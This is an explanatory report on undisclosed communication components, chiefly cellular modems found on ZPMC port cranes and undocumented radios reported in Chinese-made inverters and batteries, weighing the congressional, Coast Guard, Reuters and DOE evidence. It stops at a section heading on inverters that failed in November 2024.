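# Undisclosed communication components in Chinese-made cranes, inverters and other infrastructure equipment

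## What is an undisclosed communication component?

Inspectors from U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command found a cellular modem on a Chinese-built container crane at a US port. The modem was not in the crane's electrical schematics or the purchase contract, and port officials could not say why anyone had installed it.

An undisclosed communication component is a modem or radio inside a piece of equipment that can carry data in or out but is missing from the contract, schematic or product documents given to the buyer. Americans have reported such parts in cranes. They have also been found in solar inverters and batteries, according to a May 2025 Reuters report republished by The Watch, a magazine for military and security readers. Officials worry that someone abroad could use such a part to spy on the machine, disrupt it or shut it down. Whether anyone installed it for that purpose is a separate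 question, though public arguments often confuse the two.

### The parts and what they do

Cranes and power plants run on operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical machinery. On a crane, small and very reliable computers called programmable logic controllers run the machinery, each with a configuration written for that one crane. The operator usually watches and commands the machine through another computer, the human-machine interface (HMI), rather than dealing with the controllers directly. Anyone who takes over an HMI can do roughly what the operator can do, so it matters what else is connected to it. The modem in the opening case was connected to an HMI with full control of the spreader, the frame at the end of the crane's cables that grips a container.

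An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. Heat pumps and electric vehicle chargers also contain inverters. Software in a modern inverter controls when it connects to the grid, how much power it delivers and how it responds when the grid's voltage or frequency drifts. This software, called firmware, is stored in the device and can often be updated remotely. Firmware also controls what a communication component is allowed to do. An update can change this, so a test result applies only to the firmware version installed at the time.

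A radio module is a small ready-made circuit that sends and receives radio signals. Equipment makers usually buy it from a specialist supplier. Many modules use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and reach tens of metres, enough for a technician standing beside an inverter to read its settings on a phone. A cellular modem can let someone on another continent communicate with the equipment over a mobile phone network, bypassing the owner's network. The modem needs power, an antenna, coverage and normally a subscription with a mobile carrier.

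### Why a modem defeats a firewall

A utility that does not want its inverters to communicate with their manufacturer can put them all on one plant network with a single outside connection and place a firewall at that connection. The firewall checks each message going in or out against a set of rules and blocks any that the rules forbid. According to the Reuters text in The Watch, utilities typically do something like this with Chinese inverters to prevent direct communication back to China.

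A firewall protects the equipment only if all outside traffic passes through it. If one of the inverters contains a working cellular modem, its firmware can send data through the modem to the nearest mobile mast, and the carrier can then route it over the internet to a server anywhere in the world. Commands can come back the same way. This traffic never crosses the owner's network, so even a properly working firewall cannot block or log it.

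Modems also differ in what they can reach inside the machine. Coast Guard teams found modems in the small elevators that carry crane operators up to the cabin. Those modems are there to call emergency services when somebody gets stuck, and the teams saw no sign of a digital connection between the elevators and the cranes' internal systems. A modem wired to an emergency telephone may be nearly the same part as one wired to an HMI. A report that says only that a device "contains a cellular radio" therefore leaves out most of what an owner would need to know, including whether the radio has power and a subscription, and what it connects to.

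### Ordinary reasons for remote access

Manufacturers have many ordinary reasons for wanting a remote connection to the equipment they sell. It lets engineers diagnose faults without a site visit and update firmware, sometimes to close security holes. Usage data shows a company that has given a long warranty whether the customer ran the machine within its limits, and data from thousands of units helps it design the next model. Buyers reward this kind of service. *Sungrow and Huawei retain top positions*, a 2026 ranking of inverter makers by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives after-sales service and warranty a fifth of the total marks, though the consultancy also finds that buyers are giving cybersecurity more weight than before.

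The data could travel over the customer's network instead of a modem, but then the manufacturer would have to ask each customer's IT department for access, and ask again whenever the firewall rules change. A built-in modem works from the first day without anyone on the owner's side having to agree, which makes it both convenient and a security problem.

The Coast Guard also describes reasons for remote connections that are specific to cranes. The people who maintain a crane's computers are usually crane technicians without IT training, so they call the vendor for remote help. Some ports use cameras on the crane to read the numbers printed on containers, and the usual system sends the images over the internet to an outside vendor, commonly the European engineering company ABB, which returns the text. The main computers sit at the top of a crane as tall as a 20-story building, and the elevator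 is slow, small and sometimes unavailable, so technicians who want to avoid the stairs often install remote access themselves.

A component can be missing from the manufacturer's documents because the manufacturer never installed it, which makes it harder to infer anything about the manufacturer from the component. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party could not establish when or why the modems found on cranes were installed. The Coast Guard concluded that they did nothing to enable normal crane operations, so the legitimate reasons for installing such components in general do not explain these.

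### Four degrees of non-disclosure

People use "undisclosed" for situations that differ a good deal in what the buyer could have known.

A part may be absent from the contract because the buyer never ordered it. This can be fairly innocent, as when a manufacturer ships its current standard model with more equipment than the customer asked for. The Coast Guard lists cellular modems and security camera systems as unexpected "upgrades" that the original contract did not include or that the owner had not realized it included. The owner can at least see an unordered camera and ask about it.

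A part may be missing from the schematic, the drawing technicians use to trace how components connect. This is usually worse for the owner, who would need the schematic to find the part. A security team that bases its inventory on the drawings will leave out the modem and design defences that don't account for it. Careless record-keeping can cause the same omission as concealment, since drawings fall out of date whenever someone changes the equipment without revising them.

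A component may also go unlisted because it is switched off. It is often cheaper to build one circuit board for several models or countries, and disable the unneeded radio in firmware, than to build several boards. After the Reuters report, the US Department of Energy (DOE) examined Chinese-made inverters and noted that "as built" documents often list only the communications that someone has activated, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). Such a document can accurately describe what the device does today and still omit what it could do after an update. Whether the manufacturer has hidden anything then depends on whether one expects the documents to list functions or parts. This report's definition goes by parts, so a dormant radio missing from the documents is undisclosed.

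Finally, a component may be documented where the buyer did not look, such as in an annex, a service manual or a maintenance clause. The Coast Guard advises crane owners to scrutinize contract language that requires remote access or the installation of cellular modems, which suggests that some contracts contain such language. If the buyer received the documents, the component is disclosed, even if an inspector is surprised to find it. A component recorded only in a supplier's data sheet that the buyer never received is undisclosed.

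One part can fall under several of these descriptions, as the spreader modem did. More often, public reports give too little detail to tell which ones apply. Reuters' two unnamed sources said that the devices in the inverters were not listed in product documents, which leaves open which documents they had compared and whether the radios were active. The DOE said at the time that manufacturers' disclosure was a significant challenge, that the functionality might involve no malicious intent, and that buyers still needed to understand fully what they had received. It was working on the gaps partly through software bills of materials, which list the components of a program. These would help, but they may omit a radio that no software currently uses. Buyers would also need a hardware bill of materials, which lists all the physical parts.

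How fully a component is disclosed does not show how dangerous it is, because a documented radio can control more of a machine than a hidden one. For example, ABB makes a wireless controller for cranes built by ZPMC (Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries, a Chinese state-owned company). It uses four antennas on the crane and lets a technician on the ground take over every function and override the operator in the cabin. The feature is advertised, has obvious uses and includes built-in security controls, although the Coast Guard had yet to assess its overall security. Disclosure gives the owner a chance to guard against the risk and to decide whether to accept it.

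### Vulnerability, backdoor and implant

Reports about these components also use three words from computer security, often as though they were interchangeable.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and it can exist without a hidden part or bad intent. The Coast Guard's teams found crane computers running a version of Windows XP Embedded whose support ended in 2011, along with default passwords and shared administrator accounts. An owner can create all of these problems without Chinese involvement. With a few exceptions, the most common weaknesses were much the same as those the teams find in other operational technology.

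A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal access controls, whether left on purpose or by neglect. Official definitions disagree on whether it must be intentional. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology first defines a backdoor as "an undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system, without specifying who left it or why. A later definition in the same entry is a malicious program that listens for commands. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which reported on US cyber strategy in 2020, defines a backdoor as "an intentionally designed vulnerability", according to the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, a collection of definitions from government documents.

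A maintenance account that a programmer created for testing and forgot to remove is a backdoor by the institute's first definition but not by the commission's. An official who says that inspectors found backdoors in Chinese equipment may therefore be reporting sloppy engineering, while newspaper readers understand it as an accusation of sabotage. The broader definition suits this report better because an owner can often establish that a way in exists long before anyone can establish why.

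An implant is a part or piece of code that someone added on purpose to gain covert access. Calling a modem an implant is therefore a claim about someone's intent, which the modem alone cannot prove. One well-established software case, cited by the Coast Guard, is the SolarWinds operation. Russia's foreign intelligence service altered the code of a widely used product, the altered version went to nearly 18,000 customers, and the service then spied on a small number of them. The Coast Guard also cites a scheme that sold counterfeit Cisco network switches, built in China and Hong Kong, to civilian and government buyers. Some of the switches were for use in military aircraft. These buyers were also deceived, but the US Justice Department prosecuted the scheme as a trade in counterfeits, which does not show that an intelligence service was targeting them.

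The spreader modem was an undisclosed component. It also offered a way around the port's security, so it was a backdoor in the broad sense if anyone outside could reach it. Its location and wiring don't show whether it was an implant.

### Why the question is mostly about Chinese equipment

China builds most of the machines concerned. ZPMC made roughly 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes in the United States, the large quayside cranes that move containers between ship and dock, according to a September 2024 House investigation cited by the Coast Guard. Of 197 such cranes delivered to deep-sea ports worldwide in 2025, almost 70% came from ZPMC and more than 80% from Chinese makers including ZPMC, as van der Poel (2026) calculated in *STS 2025 order book & trends* from news reports and terminal operators' websites. These cranes last 15 to 20 years and ports often keep them longer, so Chinese cranes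 would remain in American ports well into the 2040s even if the ports stopped ordering them.

The term "Chinese-made" can be misleading, because a ZPMC crane contains parts from several countries, including some from ABB. Workers frequently assemble and configure these parts in China, and the Coast Guard attributes the risk largely to that step.

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, held 55% of the world market for solar inverters in 2024. Wood Mackenzie's *Global PV inverter shipments grew by 10% in 2024 to 589 GWac* attributes 176 of that year's 589 gigawatts to Huawei and 148 to Sungrow. TaiyangNews' *US FCC Tightens Rules On Foreign Power Inverters* dates the 55% share to 2025, probably because the underlying market report has 2025 in its title. Nine of the ten largest vendors had their headquarters in China, and no vendor outside the top two held more than 5% of the market. Of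 the 23 manufacturers in Wood Mackenzie's 2026 ranking, which scores quality rather than sales, 16 are Chinese. Together, the 23 accounted for about 90% of shipments in 2025.

A share of world shipments is a poor guide to any one country's exposure. China itself took 330 of the 589 gigawatts shipped. Huawei left the US inverter market in 2019. Sungrow led that market in 2024 but has since been pulling back from it, as Xiao (2026) reported in *Sungrow's battery storage revenue tops PV business, H1 shipments hit 25GWh*. Europe's dependence on Chinese inverters is clearer. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents competing European producers, estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve over 200 of the 338 gigawatts of solar capacity installed in Europe at the end of 2024.

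A large market share increases the potential harm, since one manufacturer's firmware or practices may be present at most of a country's ports, and foreign buyers worry about the power Chinese law gives the state over its companies. It also makes the findings harder to interpret. If four in five American cranes come from ZPMC, most unexpected modems on American cranes will be found on ZPMC cranes, even if every manufacturer is equally careless with its paperwork. To show that Chinese makers leave communication components undisclosed more often than others do, inspectors would have to search other makers' equipment just as thoroughly. All 11 crane missions that the Coast Guard describes targeted cranes made in China.

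## What was found on Chinese-built port cranes?

Investigators found cellular modems on parts of ship-to-shore cranes at one American port, and another modem in a server room at a second port. The ports' contracts with ZPMC did not include the modems. Nobody has publicly shown that anyone used them to spy on a port or interfere with a crane. Nearly all the public evidence comes from two committees of the House of Representatives and from U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command, whose findings are partly based on the same inspection.

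### Suspicion before the modems

American officials distrusted ZPMC's cranes before anyone had publicly reported a modem on one. FreightWaves' *Is China spying on American ports?* reports that in 2021 FBI agents found "intelligence gathering equipment" aboard a ship delivering cranes to the Port of Baltimore. The equipment was on the ship, so the find is poor evidence about what ZPMC builds into its cranes, but members of Congress have cited it ever since as earlier misconduct by the company.

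A Wall Street Journal investigation drew wide public attention in 2023 to national-security officials' fears about the cranes. In April of that year, House Republicans demanded answers about the cranes from Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began a joint investigation in June. In July they asked ABB, whose control equipment goes into many ZPMC cranes, for documents on its dealings with ZPMC.

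At a House hearing in February 2024, Rear Admiral John Vann, then head of Coast Guard Cyber Command, said that inspectors had found vulnerabilities in the cranes that were "there by design" but had not found malware. Lyngaas reported both statements for CNN in *Congressional probe finds communications gear in Chinese cranes, raising spying concerns*. "There by design" could describe a remote maintenance function that a vendor openly sells and an intruder could also use, so the phrase does not necessarily imply malicious intent.

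### The March 2024 disclosure

On February 29, 2024, the committees' leaders wrote to ZPMC about cellular modems and made the letter public in early March. Their summary has a slightly misleading title, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to DHS on CCP-Backed Company Operating at U.S. Ports* (2024). It describes modems on crane components at one seaport and a single modem at another, in the server room that housed the cranes' firewall and networking equipment. A separate cybersecurity investigation had found that some of the modems had active connections to the cranes' operational components.

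"Active connections" here means connections inside the machine. The summary does not specify whether any of the modems also had a live connection to a mobile network, which would normally require a subscription. If any did, the carrier's account records could help identify who installed the modem, or at least who paid for it.

The modems on the cranes could have come from the factory. The one in the port's server room might have arrived inside a cabinet of equipment that ZPMC supplied, but a port employee or contractor could equally have added it later. The committees treated both finds as the work of one company.

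Some port staff told the committees they believed the modems were for maintenance, monitoring or collecting data on crane use. The committees could not confirm this or establish when the modems were installed. But a congressional aide told CNN that the modems were already in place when port staff travelled to China to inspect the cranes. Both accounts could be true if staff from one port saw their own modems at the factory and nobody could establish when the others were installed. The presence of modems in China would do more than any other detail to narrow down who was responsible, but the only public evidence for it is an unnamed aide's description of what port staff had seen.

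The number of modems is also uncertain. The committees' summary gives no number, and the aide said only that investigators had found modems on ZPMC cranes "on more than one occasion". TheBlaze, relaying a Fox Business report, reported over a dozen modems. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese-Built Port Cranes May Be Able to Call Home On Their Own* (2024), relaying the Wall Street Journal, refers to dozens of cranes. The US had more than 200 Chinese-made cranes at the time. A dozen modems at one port could have come with a single order, while modems on dozens of cranes would suggest that fitting them was common practice. The committees described crane modems at one port and a server-room modem at another, which fits the smaller figure better.

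### The House report of September 2024

The Republican majorities of the two committees published their joint report on September 12, 2024. It runs to about 50 pages and has a classified annex that the committees withheld. Their investigators collected documents from federal security agencies, interviewed officials there, and read contracts between ports and ZPMC.

By September the committees had changed their account of what the modems were for. In their February letter, they had written that the components did not appear to contribute in any way to the operation of the cranes, which raised "significant questions as to their intended applications". In September they wrote, in a passage that The Record quoted, that the modems "were intended for the collection of usage data on certain equipment". This is close to what port staff had originally told them. The committees also called the modems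 a significant backdoor vulnerability, which is consistent with that purpose because an intruder can get in through a modem fitted to count how often a spreader opens and closes just as well as through one fitted for spying.

Much of the press coverage reported only the more alarming explanation. The Record opened its story by stating that China had placed backdoors in the cranes. The New York Post reported that a Chinese company had installed intelligence-gathering equipment on them, and the House Committee on Homeland Security reposted that line in its collection of coverage, *What They Are Saying* (2024). The committees' own central claim was conditional. They wrote that ZPMC "could, if desired, serve as a Trojan horse" for the Chinese state.

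The report's other main finding was that ZPMC had pressed ports, particularly those on the West Coast, to let it keep remote access to their cranes. The stated purpose was diagnostics and maintenance. Some ports refused, but the committees wrote that "many cave to the pressure", since customers who want the lowest price or a good warranty find it hard to refuse. The committees were concerned that ZPMC might have to pass the access on to China's intelligence agencies, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with them.

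A 2025 U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command report provides some independent support for this finding. It says that the ports with the best crane security had aggressively challenged such access requirements during contract negotiations, which suggests that suppliers had been asking for access.

Remote access of this kind differs from the modems because a port that gives ZPMC a login knows it has done so, can limit the login to certain hours and can cancel it. The requests are also weak evidence against the idea that ZPMC already had a secret way into its cranes generally, since a company with covert access would have less reason to start an argument with its customers about open access. But a modem on a spreader might not reach the systems that ZPMC's engineers wanted to service, and the cranes with modems may not have been the ones the company was asking about.

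Non-Chinese companies often supply the parts that control a crane, such as its programmable logic controllers, so some ports thought the fears overblown. The committees replied, citing the contracts, that suppliers routinely ship critical internal components to China, where ZPMC installs them, and that in some cases the components stay there for up to 18 months before the crane leaves for its port. They added that nothing in the contracts barred ZPMC from installing backdoors or altering the technology. A European-branded controller could therefore have been modified in Shanghai, but the committees reported no case of a tampered controller.

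The committees complained that ABB had failed to cooperate in good faith. ABB disputed their portrayal of the company. A spokesman said it supplies standard electrical and automation equipment for cranes in ports around the world and had answered the committee's questions "with care".

### What the Coast Guard's teams could see

The Coast Guard's evidence comes from its Cyber Protection Teams, which inspect the networks of ports and other maritime operators. The teams carried out 11 missions on Chinese-made cranes and kept monitoring sensors in place for hundreds of days in total.

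On some missions, the teams placed sensors inside the crane, including at the industrial switch that passes messages to the machinery. A sensor there can pick up commands on their way to a motor or a brake. On others, the teams monitored only the gateway of a network shared by several cranes. A sensor at the gateway records what enters and leaves the network but little of what happens within one crane, and it would miss anything that travelled through a cellular modem. The Coast Guard does not say how many of the 11 missions used each approach, so it is unclear how many could have detected a modem in use.

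A team found the spreader modem during what the Coast Guard calls a hunt mission, a search for signs of an intruder. The House committees then made the finding public and added details about the contracts and puzzled port officials. The Coast Guard's report quotes those details, so the two accounts do not independently confirm each other. The wiring evidence comes from the Coast Guard and the contract evidence from the committees.

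The Coast Guard is also more careful than most retellings about how many modems were undocumented. It refers to more than one modem on the spreader and says "these modems" were connected to a Linux-based HMI that had full control of all the technology on the spreader, but it reports only one as missing from the electrical schematics.

Full control of the spreader is serious because a ship-to-shore crane cannot work if it cannot grip containers. According to the Coast Guard, someone who got in through the modem could disrupt or disable the spreader, and could probably override the crane operator. The Coast Guard's description does not extend to the motors that move the crane along the quay or raise the boom, the long arm that reaches out over the ship. Headlines about remote control of whole cranes go beyond what the teams found on this HMI.

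The modems in the crane elevators were much less worrying because they had an obvious purpose and no apparent link to the cranes' own systems. The spreader modems have since been removed. The Coast Guard's report doesn't cover what data these modems sent or where it went, which would be the most direct evidence of how anyone had used them.

Some of the other weaknesses would have let an attacker in without a hidden modem. The teams found crane monitoring workstations reachable from outside networks, and Secure Shell, a service for logging in to a computer remotely, exposed to the public internet. Finding an undisclosed modem is probably not the most urgent task for a port whose remote login is open to the internet. After every mission, the teams recommended isolating the cranes better.

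The teams saw no active malicious activity on any of the cranes, but the Coast Guard warns against reading much into this. Most of the missions looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, not for an attacker already at work. The Coast Guard also expects a capable intruder to "live off the land", which means using functions already in the system instead of bringing in malware. For example, an intruder might log in at night through the crane's normal maintenance software, using an administrator password that six technicians share. If the port keeps a record of that login, it would look like the record of a repair. The Coast Guard concludes that without central logging and individual accounts, it is difficult to tell an intrusion from a repair with any certainty.

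Hundreds of days of monitoring would have had a fair chance of detecting crude malware that spread noisily through a crane network. But a dormant modem, or one that sent a few readings a day over the mobile network, could have gone unnoticed on many of these missions.

### Who installed the modems?

The committees became less sure who had installed the components as their investigation went on. In their February 2024 letter, they said they had concluded from their analysis that ZPMC installed them. In April, ZPMC denied responsibility for installing the modems in a letter to committee staff. In the September report, the committees wrote that the identity of those responsible, "while likely ZPMC, remains unclear". The later wording is the one to rely on, whether the committees changed it because of the denial or because they reconsidered their evidence.

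There are decent grounds for "likely". If port staff did see the modems in China, someone fitted them before delivery, while ZPMC had charge of the cranes. That would rule out the crane technicians who add remote access for their own convenience after a crane arrives. But a supplier could have sent ZPMC a unit with a modem already inside, to collect its own warranty data. In that case, ZPMC's denial could be true even though the crane left its yard with the modem installed.

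The denial is a little odd. If ZPMC had installed the modems for after-sales monitoring, its easiest defence would have been to admit it and explain what they did, since such modems are common. Marco Ayala, an industrial cybersecurity specialist, told CNN that much machinery in the maritime and oil and gas sectors has this kind of hardware for remote maintenance, and that the sites that own it do not always document it well. But a company under investigation by Congress has good legal reasons to admit nothing. No company has publicly claimed the modems.

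After some early correspondence with the committees, ZPMC said that it could not give Congress written answers without first consulting the Chinese government. A US law firm hired by ZPMC later confirmed that Chinese law required Beijing's approval for direct answers. Members of Congress could reasonably take this as proof of how closely the state controls the company. But it is nearly worthless as evidence about the modems, because ZPMC would have needed the same approval whether it was hiding a spying programme or a mix-up over parts.

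ZPMC said publicly on March 10, 2024, that its cranes "do not pose a cybersecurity risk to any ports". The company could not have known this, and the Coast Guard's later findings on passwords and outdated software contradict it for the cranes that its teams examined. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the American claims "entirely paranoia" and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to obstruct trade.

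The ports' trade body, the American Association of Port Authorities, said that there had been no known security breaches as a result of any cranes at US ports, and that its members worked with the Coast Guard and other agencies to reduce the risks. That may well be true, but ports can know only about breaches they can detect, and the Coast Guard found that crane networks commonly lacked proper monitoring of incoming and outgoing traffic.

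The association also said that even modern cranes cannot track the origin, destination or nature of cargo. That is true of the lifting machinery but too broad for cranes with cameras that read container numbers. According to the Coast Guard, an attacker with access to the camera system could learn about a port's inventories and general operations.

### Security directives

The first federal measures aimed at cranes came shortly before the public learned of the modems. On February 21, 2024, the Biden administration announced an executive order on port security and a plan to invest $20 billion in port infrastructure over five years. Two days later, the Coast Guard issued a security directive for Chinese-made cranes, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Biden Administration Announces Investment in Domestic Manufacturing of Ship-to-Shore Cargo Cranes* (2024).

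The Coast Guard later issued a second directive, 105-5, with further requirements for managing cyber risk on the same cranes. According to gCaptain, it did so because of the cranes' built-in vulnerabilities to remote access and control, and because of intelligence about China's interest in disrupting American infrastructure.

Both directives remain in force. *Foreign Adversarial Technological, Physical, and Cyber Influence* (2026), a US Maritime Administration (MARAD) advisory that replaced one from 2025, tells owners of Chinese-made cranes to comply with them. The text, which appears in Professional Mariner's *MarAd advisory*, also lists many precautions. Owners should separate the crane from the port's other networks, monitor all traffic on the crane network, and periodically check that nobody has altered the controllers' programs. They should put devices from untrusted suppliers on a separate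 network segment. Where possible, vendors should install updates in person instead of remotely.

The list does not mention cellular modems, whose traffic this kind of monitoring would miss. In its 2025 advice, the Coast Guard tells owners to inventory all their hardware, carry out routine physical audits and remove every cellular modem that the crane does not need.

A broader Coast Guard cybersecurity rule, covering US-flagged vessels and port facilities, took effect on July 16, 2025. Operators have until July 16, 2027, to appoint a cybersecurity officer, complete a first assessment and submit a security plan, according to MarineLink's *As USCG Cyber Rules Loom, Assessing Security Risks of Crew Connectivity* (2026). Many ports may therefore examine their crane networks more thoroughly in the coming months. The Coast Guard has not yet followed its crane report with a comparable public account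 of new finds. Its main lessons from working with the industry in 2025, listed in U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Command Releases Fifth Annual Cyber Trends and Insights* (2026), concern AI security tools, ships that evade sanctions and the software that runs container terminals.

### Tariffs and replacement cranes

The Biden administration imposed a 25% tariff on Chinese cranes in 2024. In October 2025, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) announced additional duties of 100% on Chinese ship-to-shore cranes and proposed other new tariffs of up to 150% (USTR, 2025).

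These duties were on hold within weeks of their announcement. The White House announced a trade deal with China on November 1, 2025, and USTR's *Notice of Modification of Section 301 Action* (2025) carried out the maritime part by suspending the crane duties, along with fees on Chinese ships, for a year from November 10. *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the government then extended the suspension by two months, through January 9, 2027. The duties could return the next day unless USTR acts again. During the public consultation, some commenters asked USTR to consider the tariffs on cargo-handling equipment separately from the ship fees, but for now the two are still handled together.

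The port association says that Chinese subsidies let ZPMC sell cranes at about half the price of competing ones, which leaves ports with almost no choice. If a rival crane costs $10 million and a ZPMC crane costs $5 million, a 25% tariff raises the ZPMC price to $6.25 million, still far below the rival's. Adding the suspended 100% duty raises it to $11.25 million, which makes the rival cheaper. In this example, the earlier 25% tariff mostly makes ports pay more for the same crane, but the later duty might change which crane they buy. The association's figure is rough, however, and ZPMC could cut its prices in response.

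Neither tariff directly addresses hidden modems. USTR based its duties on an investigation into China's dominance of shipping, logistics and shipbuilding, and they apply at the same rate whether or not a crane contains an undisclosed modem. The duties also do not affect cranes already installed at American ports.

The United States does not yet have the factories needed to replace those cranes. The $20 billion of 2024 was for port infrastructure in general, though the press has sometimes described it as money for replacing foreign cranes. Its most concrete result for cranes was a plan by PACECO, a US subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui E&S, to build them in the country for the first time in 30 years. The port association supports rebuilding domestic production but has warned that forcing ports to remove cranes before replacements are ready would damage supply chains and raise prices.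 Deliveries in 2025 show little sign of a worldwide shift away from Chinese makers, and van der Poel (2026), in *STS 2025 order book & trends*, judges that dependence on them will not be easy to reverse.

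## What was found in Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries?

In May 2025, two unnamed people told Reuters that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. The US Department of Energy later reported that its national laboratories had examined about 30 inverters. Two had communications that did not match their documentation, and the department found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions. Nobody has publicly named a manufacturer or model in either case, so the public knows less about these devices than about the crane modems.

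Discussions of hidden components often mention two other events. Inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, and an American utility removed Chinese batteries from a Marine Corps base. There is no good evidence that a hidden part played a role in either.

### The Reuters report

On May 14, 2025, Reuters cited two sources who said that experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to check for security problems had found that some solar inverters contained communication devices not listed in their product documents. One source added that, over the previous nine months, undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, had also been found in batteries from multiple Chinese suppliers.

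Reuters mentioned cellular radios only in connection with the batteries, citing one person, though retellings often place them in the inverters. The devices in the inverters could have been cellular modems or short-range Wi-Fi or Bluetooth modules. The sources said the devices could let someone get around a firewall remotely, which a Bluetooth module could not do by itself, but they were describing all the devices together, so this doesn't establish which kind was in the inverters.

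Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. The sources would not say how many devices the experts had found or who had made the equipment. Without these numbers, readers cannot tell whether such devices are common or rare. SolarQuotes' *Solar Inverter Security Scare*, written for Australian homeowners, notes that it is also unclear who the experts were and whether all the equipment was of the kind used in large power plants. An undisclosed connection would matter more at a large plant, where the operator may have installed a firewall to keep the manufacturer out. Many homeowners already connect their battery to the manufacturer's servers to use its phone app, so a second connection would add less to what the manufacturer can already do.

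In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. He was right that Reuters had been able to print few details. Still, the DOE did not deny the finds when Reuters asked about them. It said that "this functionality" might not have malicious intent, which would be an odd choice of words if the department had never come across any such devices.

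SolarQuotes also suggests a political motive for the story, since the Trump administration wants more fossil fuels and more domestic manufacturing. That could help explain why someone talked to Reuters in May 2025. It explains the finds themselves less well, because Joe Biden was still president nine months before the article, in August 2024.

Others soon treated the finds as proof of sabotage. SolarQuotes quotes one headline claiming that China was secretly installing "kill switches" in solar panels, although Reuters had not written about panels. On June 4, 2025, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Marsha Blackburn asked the Commerce Department to investigate Chinese components in the power grid. In their letter, published by Senator Rick Scott's office (2025), they cited reports that China had "already compromised the integrity of power inverters". Reuters had reported devices of unknown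 purpose. One of its two sources called them "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid", but this was a claim about how they could be used, and neither source described anyone using one.

### The Department of Energy's tests

The DOE gave its analysis, dated January 20, 2026, to some companies in the energy industry but did not publish it. The public knows about it from two news reports, one by Groom for Reuters on February 10 and one by pv magazine, which also saw a copy.

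The national laboratories inspected about 30 inverters. In two cases, the communications they observed differed from the official documentation. The department judged both differences "non-malicious" and "non-intentional", and found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined".

That sentence is narrower than the headlines about it. "No definitive evidence" allows for something suspicious that the laboratories could not resolve. "Intentionally introduced" excludes weaknesses that a manufacturer left by mistake, even if an attacker could use them. "Wireless" excludes a wired connection to the manufacturer's servers. Groom opened with the simpler statement that officials had found no evidence of malicious equipment, which is a fair summary for newspaper readers but a stronger claim than the department made.

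Neither news report explains how the department judged intent. A laboratory can test a radio to learn whether it works, what it transmits and whether it can reach the circuits that control power. To learn why the radio is missing from a document, the laboratory would probably have to ask the manufacturer or see its design files. "Non-malicious" could therefore rest largely on measurements, while "non-intentional" probably depends more on someone's explanation. It is also unclear what the two differences were. An inverter could differ from its documents because it has an extra radio or because it lacks one that the documents list.

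The department's point that "as built" documents often omit functions nobody has activated could explain some of the finds. For example, a manufacturer might buy a chip that supports both Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, activate only the Wi-Fi, and list only the Wi-Fi in the documents. An engineer who opened the inverter and identified the chip would then find an undocumented Bluetooth radio. This would fit what Reuters' sources said about the inverters, even if nobody had tried to hide the radio.

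The same explanation works less well for the cellular radios in the batteries. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth commonly come together on one cheap chip, but a cellular modem is usually a separate module with its own antenna, so a manufacturer has less reason to pay for one and leave it unused. It might still include the modem in every battery if it sells the same model in places where customers often lack reliable internet, and activate it only there.

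The department advised owners to check which communication protocols their inverters use and to disable any they do not need. This removes an easy way in for outsiders but gives less protection against the manufacturer, whose next firmware update could switch the function back on. The department also noted that manufacturers may keep access to an inverter for warranty or safety purposes, and that contracts often provide for this only "as required". An owner who signs such a contract agrees to the access without necessarily learning how often or by what route the manufacturer will use it.

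Despite this result, the department warned that complex inverter supply chains could give someone an opportunity to add malicious components. It recommended tiers of precautions for equipment from countries that the US government counts as "foreign entities of concern". The tier depends on whether there are concerns about foreign ownership, control or influence at the manufacturer and at the integrator, the company that builds the parts into a working plant. The precautions include analysing the firmware in detail and using US-based companies for operations and maintenance.

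### What the tests refute

The Reuters sources claimed that undocumented communication devices existed and were dangerous. The DOE's tests slightly support the claim that the devices existed, since two inverters did not match their documents. But the tests count against the claim that the devices were dangerous, at least for the inverters that the laboratories examined.

The laboratories may not have examined the inverters that the sources described to Reuters. According to Groom, the department carried out its analysis in response to the media reports, and the laboratories may have obtained new inverters for it. If they instead re-examined the same inverters, the sources' claims about inverters may have been based only on the two mismatches. The two news reports are consistent with either possibility. About 30 inverters is also a small sample of the models in use.

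The tests may not have covered batteries at all. Both news reports describe an examination of inverters, and pv magazine mentions batteries only when it recounts the original Reuters story. A large battery needs an inverter to feed the grid, so the laboratories could have tested some inverters that are sold with batteries. But a battery also has a management system, a computer that monitors the voltage and temperature of its cells. A manufacturer that wanted warranty data might well put a radio there, and someone testing only the inverter would miss it. The claim about cellular radios in batteries still rests on one unnamed source, as it did in May 2025, and no published test has confirmed or refuted it.

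The department's analysis of inverters deserves more weight than the two sources' alarm. The department is a named institution, and it said roughly how many units it examined and what it found. Its conclusion was also inconvenient for the US government, which has been trying to reduce its reliance on Chinese grid equipment and could have used proof of a malicious radio to support that effort.

The original Reuters report has drawn attention for longer than the tests have. In 2026, the German broadcaster DW still described it as the point when European concern intensified. DW also noted that there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

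### The inverters that stopped in November 2024

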